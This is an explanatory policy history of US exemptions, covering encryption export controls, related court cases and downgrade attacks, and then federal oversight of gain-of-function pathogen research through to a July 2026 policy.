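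VeriSign won approval to sell its certificates to these new groups, from $895 a year, according to InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*. Before issuing one, VeriSign confirmed that the company existed, that it had the right to use its web address and that the government had approved it for a certificate. AI companies now run comparable checks on users of restricted capabilities. VeriSign's checks established who the merchant was but could not show whether the merchant also let customers send each other private messages over the encrypted connection. As the exemption spread from banks to less regulated businesses, it depended more on how they behaved after approval, which was harder to check.

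### Fortify

The exemption was technically weak from the beginning because every export browser already contained the strong encryption code, and only a few instructions kept it switched off. The government could restrict who received a special certificate, but it could not stop people from altering the software on their own computers.

Farrell McKay, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free program called Fortify that did this for Netscape's browser. It checked that it recognised the exact version, then altered the browser in a few places so that it used 128-bit keys whenever possible. The browser could then make a strong connection to any website whose server supported one, with or without a special certificate. Users could restore the original browser by running Fortify again.

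In October 1997, McKay described the result as strong encryption with "no questions asked". He also wrote that he knew of no announcement that any foreign bank had been approved for Netscape's version of the scheme. If he was right, anyone with an internet connection could get full-strength encryption before the banks the exemption was meant for.

McKay gave no figures for how many people used Fortify, so it is hard to say how much it weakened the controls. Most people never change their browser's security settings, let alone modify its code, so they probably kept the weak version. But criminals and spies had the strongest reasons to use Fortify, which took only a few minutes, so the controls worked best against people the government had little interest in watching.

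### The reforms of 2000 and 2002

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would largely stop picking trustworthy private buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to any private person or business outside the seven excluded countries, usually after a single technical review of the product. This general permission replaced the separate exemptions for banks, health bodies and merchants.

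This nearly reversed the old system. Exporters had previously needed to show that a foreign buyer belonged to a trusted group, but now private buyers qualified automatically and exporters needed a licence mainly for foreign governments. Server-Gated Cryptography lost its purpose, since companies could ship browsers with the strong encryption switched on. Only people with old browsers still benefited from the special certificates, and the University of Cambridge warned in its guide that those browsers probably had other security flaws.

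Products that the bureau classed as "retail" could also be exported to foreign governments. To decide whether a product qualified, the bureau looked at how widely it sold, how it reached buyers, whether they could modify it and how much help they needed from the supplier. This was a practical concession, because a foreign ministry could easily obtain a program sold in ordinary computer shops. The rule also exempted most published source code if the exporter told the bureau where to find it.

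For the one-time review, a company sent technical details of its product to the bureau. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also examined them. The company could start selling to private buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The stated purpose was to classify products rather than delay or refuse sales. The review also gave the NSA an early look at nearly every new American encryption product, which was useful to the agency even if it approved them all.

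The Bureau of Export Administration's October 2000 rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), eased exports to the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries (Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland). Exporters could ship to these countries as soon as they had submitted a product for review, and most sales to those countries' governments no longer needed a licence. The EU was removing its own restrictions on trade with the same eight countries, and American companies had worried that European rivals would gain an advantage.

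The other main change came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed in December 2000 to stop controlling mass-market encryption products of any key length. The public can buy these products freely and install them without much help, but cannot easily change their encryption. The United States adopted the change in June 2002 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). Until then, only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits had qualified, but now those with longer keys also qualified after a 30-day review.

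Mass-market treatment lifted more controls than retail treatment did. A retail product was still a controlled encryption item, which the exporter could ship under licence exception ENC but sometimes had to report afterwards. A mass-market product that passed its review was no longer subject to the special encryption controls. Exporters could ship it to most destinations without a licence or reports, though the rules on sanctioned countries and people still applied.

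The Commerce Department's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003) shows how far product review had replaced individual licensing. In fiscal year 2002, the department received 915 review requests covering 1,538 encryption products, and it classified nearly three-quarters of the products it reviewed as retail. The year before, it had received 890 requests covering 1,405 products and classified 80% of those it reviewed as retail. Another 95 products gained mass-market status in fiscal year 2002 under the new rule, which was in effect for less than four months of that year.

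By 2002, licences had become a small part of the trade. The department approved 1,575 encryption licences worth about $2 billion in fiscal year 1998, but only 391, worth $28.2 million, in 2002. It rarely refused applications, turning down 13 in 1998 and 11 in 2002. The low refusal rate in 1998 suggests that much of the earlier licensing had delayed harmless sales, although some companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal.

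### What officials thought the controls had achieved

In the Commerce Department's reports for 1997 and 1998, the Secretary determined that the encryption controls achieved their purpose of preventing exports that would harm national security or foreign policy. The evidence in the reports was thin. Officials could point to licences they had refused, but they did not show that any terrorist or hostile government had ended up with weaker encryption as a result.

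Companies argued that foreign buyers could go elsewhere. The department replied that its 1995 study with the NSA had found claims of widespread foreign encryption inaccurate, and that American products were generally better. Its *Encryption* report for 1998 weakened this reply. It counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, against 963 American ones, and conceded that few if any customers tested the quality of the encryption before buying. Some foreign makers used the US controls in their advertising.

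The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. Clinton's order of November 1996 declared that courts could not review questions about foreign availability without exposing classified information, so companies could not challenge the government's judgement. It also asserted that American exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. This could be true if most foreigners used American software by default, because the limit would have kept much of the world's ordinary traffic easy to read for several years. Keeping that traffic readable was probably the controls' main achievement, but the reports did not claim it openly.

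By 2003 officials claimed, more modestly, that the controls were "likely" to achieve their purpose, which now included having a procedure for technical reviews. They acknowledged that more countries could make advanced encryption but were reassured that most of them were friendly. They also thought that investigators could trace commercial sales, while free open-source software was harder to restrict. Fines for violations involving encryption totaled $230,000 in fiscal year 2002.

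### What ENC still restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the system further in 2010, when it stopped requiring a 30-day review for most products. Exporters now only have to classify these products themselves and send BIS a yearly report. BIS's current rule, *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, sorts exports into several levels of control.

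American companies can send encryption to their own foreign subsidiaries without a review or a report. Private companies headquartered in the favoured countries can receive it on similar terms to develop new products. Chips, software libraries for building encryption into other products, and encryption that doesn't follow published standards still need a review, and buyers outside the favoured countries must wait 30 days.

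The strictest level covers equipment and software that could be especially useful to a foreign state or an intelligence agency. It includes high-capacity network equipment, encryption customised for a government, quantum cryptography, and tools for breaking into networks or defeating encryption. After the review, exporters can sell most of these products to private buyers, but must send sales reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice a year. Sales to government buyers outside the favoured countries generally need a licence. For tools that defeat encryption, sales to government buyers need a licence even within the favoured countries, according to *License Exception ENC*, the BIS guide for exporters. BIS added a restriction on hacking tools in 2022. ENC does not cover exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and other countries under the strictest sanctions.

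Because the rules still depend on the type of user, officials have had to decide who counts as a government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes public universities, but not state-owned banks or public hospitals for civilians. In 2016 BIS created a category of "less sensitive" government buyers, including many local and provincial authorities, that can now receive the high-capacity network equipment without a licence. Banks no longer need the special permission they had under the 1997 exemption, but because of the definition they are still not subject to the restrictions on governments.

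### FREAK and Logjam

Software still supported the weak encryption after the rules requiring it had ended. On 3 March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that a team at the French research institute INRIA had discovered. It allowed someone controlling part of the network between a browser and a website to force them to use export-grade encryption and then break it. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of HTTPS (encrypted web) servers with certificates from authorities that browsers trust still accepted the weak encryption.

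A browser and a server begin each connection by agreeing on an encryption method. They then use a longer public key to agree on the secret key for the session. Export rules had led designers to include a weak option with public keys of only 512 bits. An attacker breaks this type of public key by splitting a large number into the two primes that produced it, which is much quicker than trying every value. By 2015 anyone could do this to a 512-bit key for about $100 of rented computing.

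When the browser requested normal encryption, the attacker changed the request to specify the export version. The server replied with a 512-bit key. A correctly written browser would have rejected the key because it had not requested export encryption, but a bug in Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome made them accept it. After breaking the key, the attacker could read the session and hide the change to the original request.

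A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it affected every modern browser. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were initially vulnerable. Logjam targeted Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on keys, and many servers used the same large prime number for it. An attacker needed about a week of calculations for each prime but could then break individual connections in less than a minute. The researchers did the calculations for the most common 512-bit prime and could attack 80% of the servers that supported the export version.

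Servers still offered export encryption 15 years after it was last needed, because nobody had much reason to remove it. The SSL and TLS standards of the late 1990s, which set out how encrypted web connections work, included it, and software makers implemented it. Adrian explains in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that administrators commonly believed a server should support as many encryption methods as possible so that old browsers could connect. An old method that hardly anyone used seemed harmless. The University of Cambridge's guide had suggested the safer course of refusing weak connections and telling visitors to upgrade.

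These measurements are counts of exposed servers, not of people whose messages were read. An attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a vulnerable browser. But the exposure was broad and included Americans, whose encryption the export limits were never meant to weaken. A week after the announcement, the websites of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs service still accepted export encryption.

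Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before designers wrote them into the standards. That is probably right, although FREAK also depended on a programming mistake that let browsers accept the weak keys. Logjam is stronger evidence against the controls because it worked even on browsers that followed the standard.

Removing the old option was fairly easy once people had a reason to do it. The share of servers with browser-trusted certificates that accepted the keys used in FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week, and to 1.8% by March 2016. That month, researchers announced DROWN, a third attack that relied on export-grade encryption, in a version of SSL from 1995. It initially threatened 22% of servers with trusted certificates, including some that used the old version only for email but shared a key with a modern website.

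## Exemptions for published code and research

The exemptions for banks and merchants depended on who received the encryption, but another part of the US export rules exempts publicly available information regardless of who receives it. The rules normally don't cover software that anyone can get free, or for no more than the cost of copying and distributing it. They also don't normally cover technical information that the public can find in libraries or bookshops. Exporters of such material need neither a licence nor a licence exception. Hecker's *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (2000) explained that this covered most open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse.

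A related exclusion covers fundamental research that nobody has published yet. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so without the exclusion a professor might need a licence to discuss an experiment with a foreign doctoral student. Under a policy President Reagan set in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any research it needs to keep secret. A laboratory can lose the exclusion by accepting a sponsor's limits on publication. The exclusion covers knowledge but not equipment, so the professor can teach the student how a controlled laser works but may need a licence to ship one abroad.

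In the 1990s the government denied both exclusions to encryption software, but not to books.

### Karn's book and floppy disk

The State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, exempted "technical data" in the public domain. But it classed encryption software as a weapon rather than as technical data. In February 1994, Philip Karn, a software engineer in San Diego, tested how far this went by asking whether the controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. Programmers write and read source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

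The department replied within three weeks that the book could be exported freely. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and officials told him that it was a "defense article" and needed a licence. The U.S. Department of State (1994) rejected his appeal that October, adding that the code was of "such a strategic level" that it should remain controlled, although any foreigner could type it in from the book.

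Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He still upheld the control because it was meant to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress Karn's ideas. He found it rational to treat the book differently because using the printed code took more time and effort. He declined to consider whether the control achieved anything when the same code was already available abroad, because he saw that as a foreign policy judgement for the president.

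Karn supplied some of the best evidence against his own case when he scanned some of the printed code to show that the difference between book and disk was trivial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Appellees*, filed when he appealed, recounts that the scanner confused zeros with the letter O and vertical bars with the letter I. Karn corrected the mistakes he could see, and the compiler then found more. When the program finally compiled, it gave wrong results, partly because the book itself contained errors. Karn, an expert who had helped edit the book, needed another hour to find the last error. The government argued that few people abroad would manage as well. It also said it could not let the public-domain exemption cover encryption software, because anyone could then free a program for export "simply by placing it in the public domain".

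The Commerce Department kept the distinction when it took over. Its exclusions for published information, fundamental research and teaching did not cover encryption software, but a separate exclusion for printed matter still applied. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the note explaining this "intriguing if somewhat baffling". Posting source code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it.

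Karn asked Commerce about the disk in July 1997. Its Bureau of Export Administration replied in *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997) that the disk still needed a licence because of the code's "functional capacity", whatever its value as information.

### The PGP books

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, openly explained that this was because readers could scan the code and the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book from public libraries. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP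 sourcecode*, described reconstructing the program from the book at the University of Bremen. International distributors sold the book although the State Department had not cleared it for export.

In June 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the source code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. The books used a typeface that scanners could read easily, according to *The History of Code is Free Speech* by Hoffman (2020), who was a manager at the company. Hoffman gave a boxed set to an activist, who sent it abroad by courier. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy campaigner, and other activists had bought the books and taken them to Norway. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, according to Financial Cryptography (2008). On 11 August the finished code appeared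 on the University of Oslo's website, where anyone could download it.

Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), a notice in a computer security newsletter, questioned whether any court had approved this route. Apparently none had, but the regulations stated that a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to them. The electronic copy was made in Norway, so nobody had exported one from the United States. Schumacher stressed that Zimmermann and PGP Inc. had no part in the scanning, which was prudent because the rules also restricted Americans from helping foreigners develop encryption.

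Hoffman recalls that Commerce officials questioned the company's lawyer and told him two weeks later that selling a book was legal. He gave this account more than 20 years after the events, and he mistakenly says that encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list after the books left the country.

The books' main effect was to provide a lawful copy of PGP to anyone who wanted to stay within the rules. They probably did little to increase foreigners' access, because someone had already put an illegal copy of version 5.0 on a Dutch server. They also exposed a flaw in the government's argument against Karn. The government had considered how hard it would be for each foreign reader to scan a book, but only one group had to succeed, and everyone else could download the result. Scanning also became easier. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) reports that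 two people scanned and proofread the next version, PGP 5.5.

The Commerce Department had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but it never used that right. A licence requirement for books would have been very hard to defend in court, where the rules on electronic code were already under serious challenge.

### Bernstein and the free-speech argument

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a short program that uses a hash function to encrypt messages. Hash functions reduce a file to a short fingerprint that reveals whether someone has altered it. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that this distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code or even his academic paper about it. He sued in February 1995, and a few months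 later the department conceded that the paper did not need a licence.

Bernstein's case rested on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to one another, and that the export rules required them to get permission to do so. The government replied that code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer without conveying any information to the user. It said it was regulating the code's function, not its expression.

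A trial judge ruled for Bernstein three times, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority noted that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. It also thought the government's argument went too far, because once computers could obey spoken commands, officials could demand a licence for speaking to one.

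The licensing procedure then counted heavily against the government. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. The Ninth Circuit called its ruling narrow and did not hold that all software is speech, so a licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might have survived.

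Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech. He accepted that Bernstein might use it to explain an idea, but thought most people who obtained it wanted to keep their messages secret and would never read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, without striking them down for everyone. Nelson's description of most users is hard to dispute, but rules aimed at them also covered the few researchers who did read the code, including some who were looking for its flaws.

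The ruling never took full effect. In September 1999 the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

### Junger and the questions left open

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter from his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a licence to send the same chapter electronically. A federal judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people nearly always export encryption code for what it does rather than to communicate ideas.

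The Sixth Circuit reversed this in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court said that judges should still consider the code's function when deciding whether a particular restriction is justified, and that national security might outweigh the interest in free exchange. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The court found that the evidence did not settle whether the restriction was justified, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules.

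Neither case therefore settled whether the government may require a licence for source code if it shows a serious danger and provides a fair procedure. The question is even harder for object code, because hardly anyone reads it. The Supreme Court never took up the question for either kind of code.

Bernstein then challenged the new rules. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer said at a hearing in October 2002 that regulators did not want researchers at a conference to email them every time they changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat, and said that he could return if one arose. Researchers gained a kind of safe harbour, but it rested on a lawyer's assurances in one case rather than on the text of the rules.

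*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog post, accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The White House announced the reform four months after Bernstein won on appeal, which fits the accusation. But software companies had also been pressing for the reform for years, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for it.

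### The source-code exception of 2000

The January 2000 rule created an exception, in section 740.13(e) of the export regulations, for publicly available encryption source code. Authors could post their code online without a review if they did not charge a fee or royalty for commercial products based on it. They had to email the Bureau of Export Administration the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. The bureau estimated this would take five minutes. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone.

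Authors also no longer had to screen out foreign downloaders. Knowingly sending the code to Iran, Cuba or the five other excluded countries remained illegal, but posting it where people there could download it did not count as knowingly sending it. This was a large concession, but probably unavoidable if Americans were to take part in open-source projects. Some companies had moved encryption work abroad to avoid the old rules. Financial Cryptography recorded that C2Net, an American software firm, had its encryption written by an offshore team.

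The exception first covered only source code, which left out most users, who want a ready-to-run program. In October the U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) extended it to object code compiled from eligible source code, if the object code was also free.

Later rules treated published encryption more like other published information. In 2011 BIS removed free object code of this kind from the export rules. In 2016 it removed the source code too, provided the author had sent the email, and moved the provision to section 742.15(b). In March 2021, 27 years after Karn's first letter, code on a disk like his gained nearly the same treatment as the book. Authors now have to send the email only if their code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published.

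### What a publication test ignores

Officials applying this exemption don't have to decide what counts as a bank, or judge motives as a jury must under the biological weapons statute. The exemption therefore takes little work to administer, and officials can't easily use it against people they dislike.

After August 1997, no American official could have recalled PGP 5.0 from the computers that had downloaded it. Openly released AI models cannot be recalled either. A hostile intelligence service can also get published code on the same terms as a student.

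An exemption for published information can also favour the less cautious choice. An engineer who privately sends controlled technical information to one trusted colleague abroad may need a licence, whereas publishing the same information may free it from control. This did little damage in the case of encryption, because the code protects whoever uses it and wider use makes most people safer. The same rule would be a poor one for instructions that help attackers more than defenders.

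The main benefit of publication is that outsiders can look for mistakes. The Ninth Circuit noted that cryptographers can compile published code and test it. In May 2000 Germano Caronni, a security researcher, reported that PGP 5.0 could generate predictable keys on Linux and similar systems if it made them without keyboard input. The program asked the operating system for random bytes, but a programming error made it store the number of bytes it had received, which was always one, instead of the random byte itself. An attacker who knew this might have been able to guess the keys. The faulty code had been public since 1997, so anyone could have found the error, but nearly three years passed before someone reported it.

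## Exemptions by type of research in pathogen policy

The criminal law on biological weapons does not prohibit peaceful research, so the US government controls risky pathogen experiments mainly through rules on which ones it will fund. Exemptions from these rules have mostly depended on the type of experiment.

In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can cause fatal pneumonia.) Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Supporters of the research hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while opponents feared that an altered virus would escape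 or that someone would copy it.

The argument had begun in 2012, when two teams published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Unrelated accidents at government laboratories added to the alarm. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, recounts that in June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing they had killed it. A month later, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a Food and Drug Administration cold room.

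The pause had two exemptions. Researchers could go on testing naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to strengthen the viruses. The head of the agency that had chosen to fund a project could also exempt it if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions. Either officials had drawn the pause too broadly or the exemptions were fairly easy to get.

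### The 2017 framework

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began reviewing individual proposals instead. Officials called the scheme P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It applied to research funded by HHS agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research.

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that was probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. An "enhanced" one resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. The department reviewed only proposals likely to create, transfer or use one. Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

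Under Section II.C, a pathogen also did not count as enhanced if scientists modified it during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, or while developing or producing vaccines. OSTP had used the same wording that January in its guidance to all departments.

The vaccine exclusion was meant to keep reviews from delaying flu vaccine production. Manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in hens' eggs, where many natural strains grow poorly, so laboratories combine them with a strain that grows well. Faster growth is a gain of function in the literal sense. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter in February, which leaves manufacturers about six months, and a three-month review would take half of that. The surveillance exclusion is harder to explain, because sampling and sequencing a virus don't alter it. The exclusion could matter only if researchers also modified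 the viruses they found.

A virologist seeking money to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals would probably apply to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on infections. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes how such proposals were reviewed. The university's own reviewers had to approve the work, and outside scientists judged its merit. If NIAID was considering funding it, an internal committee decided whether the proposal needed departmental review.

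If the committee decided that the virologist's proposal did not need review, perhaps because the work counted as vaccine development, NIAID could fund it without sending it to the department. She did not need a waiver, because the definition itself excluded such work. Otherwise, she could accept the review, remove or change the experiments that triggered it, or submit a new proposal.

At the department, a group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law and ethics applied eight criteria. These required, for example, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well and that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group had to recommend against any project that failed even one criterion, but NIAID made the final funding decision.

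NIAID therefore decided which of its own proposals were exempt. The framework required it to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but HHS gave no standard for applying this phrase. GAO warned in 2023 that officials could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently, and that HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should review. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to set a standard, and had not carried it out by December 2025.

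### What the department reviewed

The department reviewed four projects while the framework was active, according to HHS's *Research Reviews*. Two concerned how bird flu spreads between mammals. NIH had funded both after reviews in 2013, but the researchers had to spend the money on other work because of the 2014 pause. NIAID referred both projects to the department in 2018. The review group accepted them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and agreed that no safer method would work as well. NIAID released the money in 2019.

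The group rejected the enhancement work in the other two projects, which NIAID referred in 2019 and 2024. The 2019 project, part of a network of influenza research centres, went ahead without the enhancement work. NIAID funded no part of the 2024 project. HHS has not published either proposal because it did not fund the work, so outsiders cannot compare what the group rejected with what it accepted.

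Four projects is a small number compared with the 200 to 300 or so proposals and projects a year that NIH told GAO it supported involving the dangerous agents on a separate dual-use list, but most research on such agents doesn't try to strengthen them. Of the eleven projects that had stayed under the 2014 pause, only two reached the department. The other nine presumably ended, changed or fell outside the new definition.

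The framework may have prevented more experiments than these figures show, since scientists could drop an experiment to avoid review. NIAID may also have cleared work that it should have referred. HHS did not publish how many proposals its agencies changed or rejected because of risk, so the low number of reviews is poor evidence that the exemptions worked well.

### The EcoHealth grant

The best-documented case of officials classifying borderline work dates from 2016, during the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH emails in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* record how staff decided that the pause did not cover EcoHealth's experiments. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of NIH's oversight, obtained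 the emails through a lawsuit.

In a progress report filed a month late, in May 2016, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had built two hybrid viruses the previous September by putting genes from newly discovered bat viruses into another bat virus, WIV1. EcoHealth now wanted to test whether the hybrids could infect mice carrying human genes, and to build similar hybrids from MERS. NIH staff asked why the pause did not apply.

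Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's director, replied that the hybrids were "SARS-like" rather than SARS, and that nobody had shown WIV1 to infect people. He cited an experiment in which SARS became less infectious after researchers gave it WIV1's spike, the protein coronaviruses use to enter cells. He promised to stop the work and tell NIH if any hybrid proved more dangerous.

An internal NIH committee discussed the case by email. One senior member agreed that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS work was more likely to produce a gain of function, but found Daszak's promise sufficient. Several colleagues said they had no concerns. Another official later asked whether anyone needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's safety arrangements, but the committee did not seek a formal outside assessment. In July, NIH allowed the work on condition that EcoHealth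 stop and report if a hybrid grew ten times as well as expected.

One virus exceeded NIH's limit at certain points in an experiment and was far more infectious in the mice than WIV1. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, and in 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

Daszak and Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, testified to Congress that the experiments did not meet the pause's definition of covered research. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the 2017 framework did not cover the work either, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected humans. It said it had added the growth limit as a precaution. EcoHealth maintained that it had included the result in its 2018 progress report and that the difference in growth had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The hybrids were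 too distantly related to the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic to have been its source.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the approval a clear violation of the pause, which applied to "SARS viruses" in the plural. U.S. Right to Know also pointed out that Daszak's letter omitted a team's conclusion, three months earlier, that viruses like WIV1 could infect people directly. One hybrid carried a spike gene from another bat virus, SHC014, and Daszak had said in 2015 that research on SHC014 made it "a clear and present danger".

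Whether the pause covered an experiment depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand, so the later result does not prove that NIH misclassified it. The defenders' narrow reading of "SARS" was also possible. But the critics have the stronger case on procedure, because the omitted evidence was available in 2016 and the committee relied heavily on the applicant's own account of the risks. The growth limit was a sensible precaution because growth could be measured, but NIH depended on EcoHealth to measure it and report any breach.

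### The advisory board's objection to blanket exclusions

In January 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government, proposed a wider definition of enhanced pathogens. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that the board wanted to cover pathogens that were only moderately transmissible. The board feared that officials would overlook risky work if they looked only for pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent.

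The board also advised ending the "blanket exclusions" for surveillance and vaccine work. Both labels describe an experiment's purpose, but its risk depends on what it produces. Some researchers, for example, want to protect wild animals with vaccines that spread from one animal to another, because they can't inject every bat or ape. GAO classed an attempt to develop such a vaccine against Ebola in African wildlife as gain-of-function research of concern, because the researchers made an infectious agent more infectious. Because the work was also vaccine development, Section II.C would apparently have excluded it from review.

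In a commentary that month, *Virology under the Microscope*, more than 150 virologists argued that existing rules already controlled dangerous work strictly and that further restrictions could leave the world less prepared for outbreaks. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, made a similar case to a Senate committee. She accepted that the US system was imperfect but thought it was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz, 2024).

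The virologists' best argument was that review would cause delay. HHS officials told GAO that adding a new pathogen such as the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list would burden clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during an emergency. The law let HHS waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. The select agent list is part of a different programme, but reviewing every vaccine strain could cause the same problem. However, a reviewer could probably clear routine strains as a group without also exempting a self-spreading vaccine.

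### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 OSTP issued a policy to replace the 2017 guidance and two older policies on dual-use research. COGR, an association of research institutions, wrote that the new policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that needed review. But the policy kept the "reasonably anticipated" test and the rule that natural pathogens did not count as enhanced. Under NIH's plan for carrying it out, researchers would still be the first to decide whether their work might be covered, and a committee at their own institution would then check.

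The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's plan and announced that NIH would accept no new applications for such research, so the 2024 arrangements were never tested.

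In June, NIH told grant holders to review their own projects for anything that met the order's definition. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere. The definition covered research that made a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, even if the agent could not cause a pandemic. This helps explain why about half of the 40 projects that agencies suspended were on tuberculosis. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that the suspensions also stopped some antibody research not directly connected to a pathogen.

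### The July 2026 policy

The replacement policy came almost 11 months late, in July 2026. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) noted that the policy bases oversight on the potential consequences of research instead of a list of pathogens. The U.S. Government now refuses to fund any dangerous gain-of-function research, so an institution cannot get such work approved by adding safety measures, as the two bird flu projects did in 2018.

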